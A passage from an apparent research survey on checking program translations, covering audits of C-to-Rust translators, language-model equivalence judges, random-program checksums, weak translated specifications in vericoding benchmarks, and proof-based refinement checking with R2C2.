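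An AI assistant grouped the differences into defects and labelled them. Hassnain then labelled 12 cases without seeing its answers. His labels matched the assistant's on the cause of all nine defects in that sample, but differed on whether to count two of the 12 cases. He also added three of the exclusion rules after seeing the cases they cover. The total of 160 could therefore shift somewhat under different rules, although the worked cases don't depend on any borderline judgement.

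His four recommendations each address a fault that he found:

- **Compare every output on inputs that the repair loop never saw.** Where the systems recorded their inputs, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations appear only on inputs that the check never ran. CruxEval-X's builders also let models repair failed translations, and accepted them by the same single test.
- **Check that a verifier reaches its assertion.** One deliberately wrong translation would have exposed VERT's problem, since the bounded check would have passed it.
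- **Release exactly what the check accepted.** FLOURINE's check rejected all six of its defective files, but the published collection contains them as successes. In one, a function should pack four small numbers into a large one. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337, which is simply their sum. In all, 20 of the 286 files that Hassnain tested were rejected versions.
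- **Report how the check was tested.** Only one of the 34 systems, Heimdall, tried its check on translations known to be wrong.

The last of these would also help readers who rely on published success rates. When Wang and colleagues compared Reboot with C2SaferRust, they repeated the C2SaferRust builders' report that the translation of `tail`, which prints the end of a file, passed all its tests. In the version Hassnain re-tested, `tail -c 3` prints the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes.

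## Model judges, generated programs and proof: checks beyond a fixed test suite

Hassnain found errors by running published translations on new inputs, but somebody had to choose the inputs and write a harness for each system. Other researchers have tried to avoid that work or cover more inputs by asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent, testing a translator on randomly generated programs, or proving equivalence.

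### GPT-4o as a judge in MultiOOP

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a model judge to check MultiOOP, the benchmark they present in *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*. It has 267 tasks in each of six languages (Python, C++, Java, C#, PHP and JavaScript), and the model being tested has to write classes instead of single functions. The tasks come from a Python benchmark of 431 tasks. The team dropped the other 164, including those that return nested lists or need special Python libraries, and so removed some of the cases where the languages differ most.

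A rule-based translator turns the Python code into a language-neutral form and then fills in templates for the target language. It compares inputs and outputs across languages and revises a translation if they differ. In a trial on 50 examples, 98% were correct and equivalent in all six languages.

GPT-4o then compared the Python code with its translation for every task. The prompt asks for a 1 if the two produce the same output for any input and a 0 if not, with no explanation. Two professional programmers scored the translations in the same way, and the paper averages their scores:

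| Target language | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by the programmers |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 99.63% | 98.88% |
| Java | 100% | 99.63% |
| C# | 98.13% | 98.13% |
| JavaScript | 99.63% | 99.51% |

The agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o can detect the few bad translations, because a judge that always answered 1 would also have come within two points of the programmers. The programmers rejected an average of three C++ translations and one Java translation. GPT-4o rejected one in C++ and none in Java, so if the programmers were right, it caught at most one of those four. In C#, both rejected five, but the paper doesn't report whether they were the same five.

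GPT-4o also accepted every PHP translation, but a correctly translated check can still be less fair to programs in one language than in another. MultiOOP has a second score that also requires the class and function names from the description to appear in the program. This requirement lowers GPT-4o mini's score from 58.9% to 48.1% in Python, but from 57.6% to 4.4% in PHP. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to a weak grasp of object-oriented concepts. It seems more likely that the name check suits PHP programs badly, since the model passes the ordinary tests about equally often in both languages.

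### CETBench: does the judge notice a real difference?

Measuring a judge properly requires program pairs already known to be equivalent or not, including many that are not. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a collection, CETBench, built from programming-contest solutions. A pair starts as two copies of one program, two different correct solutions, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to different problems. A script then makes one to five small edits.

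Each of the seven types of edit has a harmless version and a breaking version. For example, one harmless edit negates an `if` condition and swaps the two branches, which leaves the result unchanged. The breaking version negates the condition without swapping the branches.

An edit meant to be harmless is kept only if the program still passes all the contest's tests, and one meant to break the program is kept only if it fails at least one. The "different" labels on broken programs are therefore certain, but an "equivalent" label on two separately written solutions can be wrong if the tests are too weak.

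The table shows how often four judges gave the right answer on edited Python pairs:

| Judge | Copies, harmless edits | Copies, breaking edits | Two correct solutions, harmless edits | Two correct solutions, breaking edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 76.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 70.7% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 54.8% | 92.6% |

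A copy with a breaking edit resembles a line-by-line translation with a mistake in it, which is the case that matters most for MultiOOP. GPT-4o missed 19% of these breaking edits, and 24.5% when Oza and colleagues left out variable renaming, whose breaking version is easy to spot.

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 translations are faulty, and GPT-4o does as well as it did on the Python copies. It would flag about 16 of the faulty translations and 29 good ones. A person could then read 45 translations instead of 1,000, which makes the model useful as a filter. But four faulty translations would remain, so the benchmark couldn't be called verified.

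For pairs of one Java and one Python program, the answers were right this often:

| Judge | Two correct solutions, unedited | Two correct solutions, harmless edits | Two correct solutions, breaking edits | One correct and one incorrect solution, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88% | 83% | 47% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 65% | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano | 74% | 72% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 49% | 93% | 92% |

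Oza and colleagues conclude that judging equivalence is harder across languages. GPT-4o did do worse on equivalent pairs, accepting about 73% of the unedited Python pairs but only 66% of the cross-language ones. GPT-5-nano, however, did slightly better across languages than within Python.

GPT-5.1 is good at rejecting bad pairs, but it also rejects half of the good ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it requires identical outputs "for any input" and leaves out the problem description, so the judge doesn't know the domain $D$. If two correct contest solutions differ only on inputs that the contest rules out, "no" is the right answer to the prompt as written, but CETBench counts it as wrong.

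Other rejections are plain mistakes. In one printed pair, both programs compute the same two numbers from the quotient and remainder of a division by 7, but one also contains two functions it never calls. Mistral 7B described these functions as part of what the program does and concluded that the programs solve different problems.

The collection's main Python test set has 4,800 pairs, but according to the training details, they come from only eight contest problems.

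### How good are model judges in 2026?

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolyHuman, a dataset of 5,035 contest problems with human-written solutions in C++, Java and Python. The experiments used 500 of these problems. When both programs were in the same language, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly identified 80–84% of equivalent pairs and 83–93% of non-equivalent pairs. On an older collection of programs about eight lines long, its accuracy was 97%.

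Their labels also have a weakness, because they count a solution as incorrect if the contest rejected it for any reason, including running too slowly. A slow program may still give the right answers, and a judge that calls it equivalent to a fast one is then marked wrong even though the two programs' outputs match.

Sun and colleagues conclude that current models don't reliably recognise equivalence within or across languages. o4-mini labelled more non-equivalent pairs as equivalent as the problems got harder, and its answers changed noticeably between identical runs. Taking the majority answer over several runs might help with such a model, but it did little for the three small models that Oza and colleagues tried, which mostly repeated the same mistake.

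The study includes newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, only in a close reading of 81 pairs. The team chose pairs that o4-mini repeatedly misjudged, so the results don't measure the other two models' overall accuracy. The strongest models of late 2026 may well be better judges than any in these tables. A builder can test one by planting errors in good translations and counting how many it catches, as Hassnain did to test his harnesses. It also matters how many good translations the judge rejects, because both error rates vary widely between models.

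### Random programs with a running checksum

Another approach is to test the translator on programs nobody has seen before. *Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) uses Csmith, the generator that Yang, Chen and colleagues used to test compilers in 2011. Csmith generates random C programs that update a checksum as they run. A checksum is a single number calculated from many values, so a change in any of them almost always changes it.

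The method has four steps:

1. Csmith generates a C program.
2. A compiler turns it into x86 machine code, and running that code gives the reference checksum.
3. The model translates the machine code into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers use.
4. A compiler turns the translation back into machine code, and a script compares its checksum with the reference.

An invented example shows why intermediate values are useful. C programmers often write `(a % 3 + 3) % 3` to get a remainder that is never negative. Here is a literal Python translation, split into steps, with a simple checksum that multiplies its old value by 31 and adds the newest result:

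| Step | Result in C | Checksum in C | Result in Python | Checksum in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = -7` | -7 | -7 | -7 | -7 |
| `r = a % 3` | -1 | -218 | 2 | -215 |
| `r = (r + 3) % 3` | 2 | -6756 | 2 | -6663 |

The checksums first differ at the second step, which locates the difference. An ordinary test would compare only the final result, which is 2 in both languages. But the two functions return the same result for every integer, so the checksum rejects a translation that is equivalent by the usual definition. Anyone who adds checksums to a benchmark has to decide whether intermediate values count as results.

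Näumann and colleagues compare only the final checksum, so their score shows that a translation went wrong but not at which instruction. They tested Meta's LLM Compiler, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,024 programs:

| Machine code | Translations that compiled | Matching checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Without optimisation | 566 | 338 (33.0%) |
| With strong optimisation | 919 | 643 (62.8%) |

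Two conventional decompilers, RetDec and McToll, produced no correct translations. The paper splits the failures into crashes and wrong checksums, but those numbers don't add up to its totals.

Textual similarity did not predict whether a translation was correct. For the unoptimised code, one version of BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts, averaged 0.77 for both correct and incorrect translations.

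A Csmith program takes no input, so one run is enough to check whether the translation gives the same checksum. A matching checksum doesn't rule out every mistake in the translation, because an error in a branch that never runs has no effect. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the answer, which it may have done with HumanEval.

The score's relevance to HumanEval is less clear. Csmith's programs are mostly integer arithmetic, and the 2011 version generated no strings or floating-point numbers. Such programs wouldn't test how `rounded_avg` rounds halves or how `unique` sorts. The method also covers only C and code derived from it. Näumann and colleagues acknowledge that random programs may differ from the model's training data, but argue that a good model should handle them anyway. That is reasonable for a decompiler, which has to handle unusual code. A benchmark of everyday programming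 would need a generator that produces strings, lists and library functions in every source language.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input. The hexagonal number function from VERT computes $n(2n-1)$ in C, and a correct Rust translation could use a loop to add up $1 + 5 + 9 + \dots + (4n-3)$.

A bounded check that follows at most ten iterations of the loop can establish that the programs agree for $n$ from 0 to 10, but for this function eleven tests would do the same. Bounded checks are more useful when a small bound still allows many inputs. For example, there are $2^{320}$ lists of ten 32-bit integers, which is too many for any computer to test one by one, but a model checker can check them all at once.

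To cover every $n$, we need a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here it is that after $k$ rounds the total is $k(2k-1)$. This is true for $k = 0$, and the next round adds $4k+1$:

$$k(2k-1) + 4k + 1 = 2k^2 + 3k + 1 = (k+1)\bigl(2(k+1)-1\bigr)$$

So the statement is still true after round $k+1$, and the programs agree for every $n$. This argument assumes integers have no size limit, so a proof for real C and Rust code must also deal with overflow or restrict $D$ to values of $n$ small enough to avoid it.

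A proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean checks each step of an argument like this by computer, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. In VERT's released check, for instance, the assertion that compares the two programs was unreachable.

### When a translated specification proves too little

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (an extension of Rust), all of which support such proofs. To get more tasks, the team had language models translate specifications from one language to another.

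One task adds two binary numbers, which the program receives as lists of zeros and ones. The specification has two conditions: the result must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must be the sum of the two inputs. Suppose a lazy program always returns an empty list. Whether it passes depends on how much of the specification survives translation:

| Translated specification | Can the lazy program be proved correct? |
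|---|---|
| Both conditions | No |
| Only zeros and ones | Yes, because an empty list contains nothing else |
| `ensures true` | Yes, as can any program that finishes |

Bursuc and colleagues used a model judge to look for translations with specifications such as `ensures true`, a condition that always holds, and people also read a random sample. The team later inspected five successful solutions for each language and problem source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were still too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

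These shares are for solved tasks only, where weak specifications are probably overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy. If 10% of specifications were trivial and models solved all of those but only 40% of the rest, trivial specifications would make up 22% of solved tasks.

Scores are hard to compare across such languages. At least one of nine models solved 93.2% of the HumanEval tasks in Dafny, 26.1% in Verus and 8.1% in Lean. Part of the gap comes from the languages. Dafny's integers have no limit, while a Verus program uses Rust's fixed-size integers and needs a proof that they don't overflow. But the Lean specifications come from a separate benchmark, so they may also be stricter than the Dafny ones.

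Two programs that meet the same faithful specification can still differ if the specification allows more than one answer. For example, a specification for `rounded_avg` could require an integer no more than one half away from the average. If the average is 970.5, both 970 and 971 satisfy it. A Dafny program that rounds halves to the even number and a Rust program that rounds halves up could both be proved correct and still return different results.

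### Proving a Rust translation against its C source

A direct comparison avoids this problem, because the source program serves as the specification. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, present a system called R2C2 that proves such theorems in Rocq. It establishes refinement, which means that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program was allowed to do:

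$$\text{Behaviours}(\text{Rust}) \subseteq \text{Behaviours}(\text{C})$$

Under refinement, if the C program has only one possible result for an input, the Rust program must return that result. If the C program's behaviour is undefined, any result is allowed. This excludes undefined behaviour from the comparison automatically, whereas Hassnain needed several separate checks.

C and Rust have no shared mathematical definition, so R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR and analyses the compiled versions. The compiled programs may still store the same data differently. In the paper's example, a function copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The C version stores the copy in a plain block of memory, while the Rust version uses a `Vec`, which also records its length. R2C2 represents both as the same abstract list. The proof starts the two programs with equal lists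 and follows them step by step to show that they return the same answer.

AI agents write the part of the proof that is specific to each pair of programs. Rocq then checks it, so a mistaken or dishonest agent can't get an invalid proof accepted. Letting models check their own reasoning would be riskier. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models accepted 27 of 411 proof steps (6.6%) that an automatic solver had shown to be false.

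Kim and colleagues tried R2C2 on model-written translations of 519 C programs from VERT's collection. It proved 486 of them correct without a bound and found inputs that expose errors in three others. Neither VERT nor RustAssure finds these inputs. R2C2 neither proved nor refuted the remaining 30, so at most 33 of the 519 can be wrong. Hassnain found 48 defective translations among the published VERT translations, so these can't be the same set.

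With the model gpt-6.1-sol, a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. At that price, checking a benchmark the size of HumanEval would cost about $480 per language pair.

For now, R2C2 can't do this for most of the benchmarks in question. It handles C and Rust programs with a single public function, and its largest example is a small image-compression library. Python and Java don't normally compile to LLVM IR, so they would need a different common representation. The theorem also relies on descriptions of what library functions do, and an error in one could invalidate a proof, as a badly translated specification could.

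*Heimdall* (2026) also requires formal equivalence before accepting a translation from C to Rust, but only for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The kernel runs only eBPF programs that are certain to finish, which makes them easier to analyse than ordinary code.
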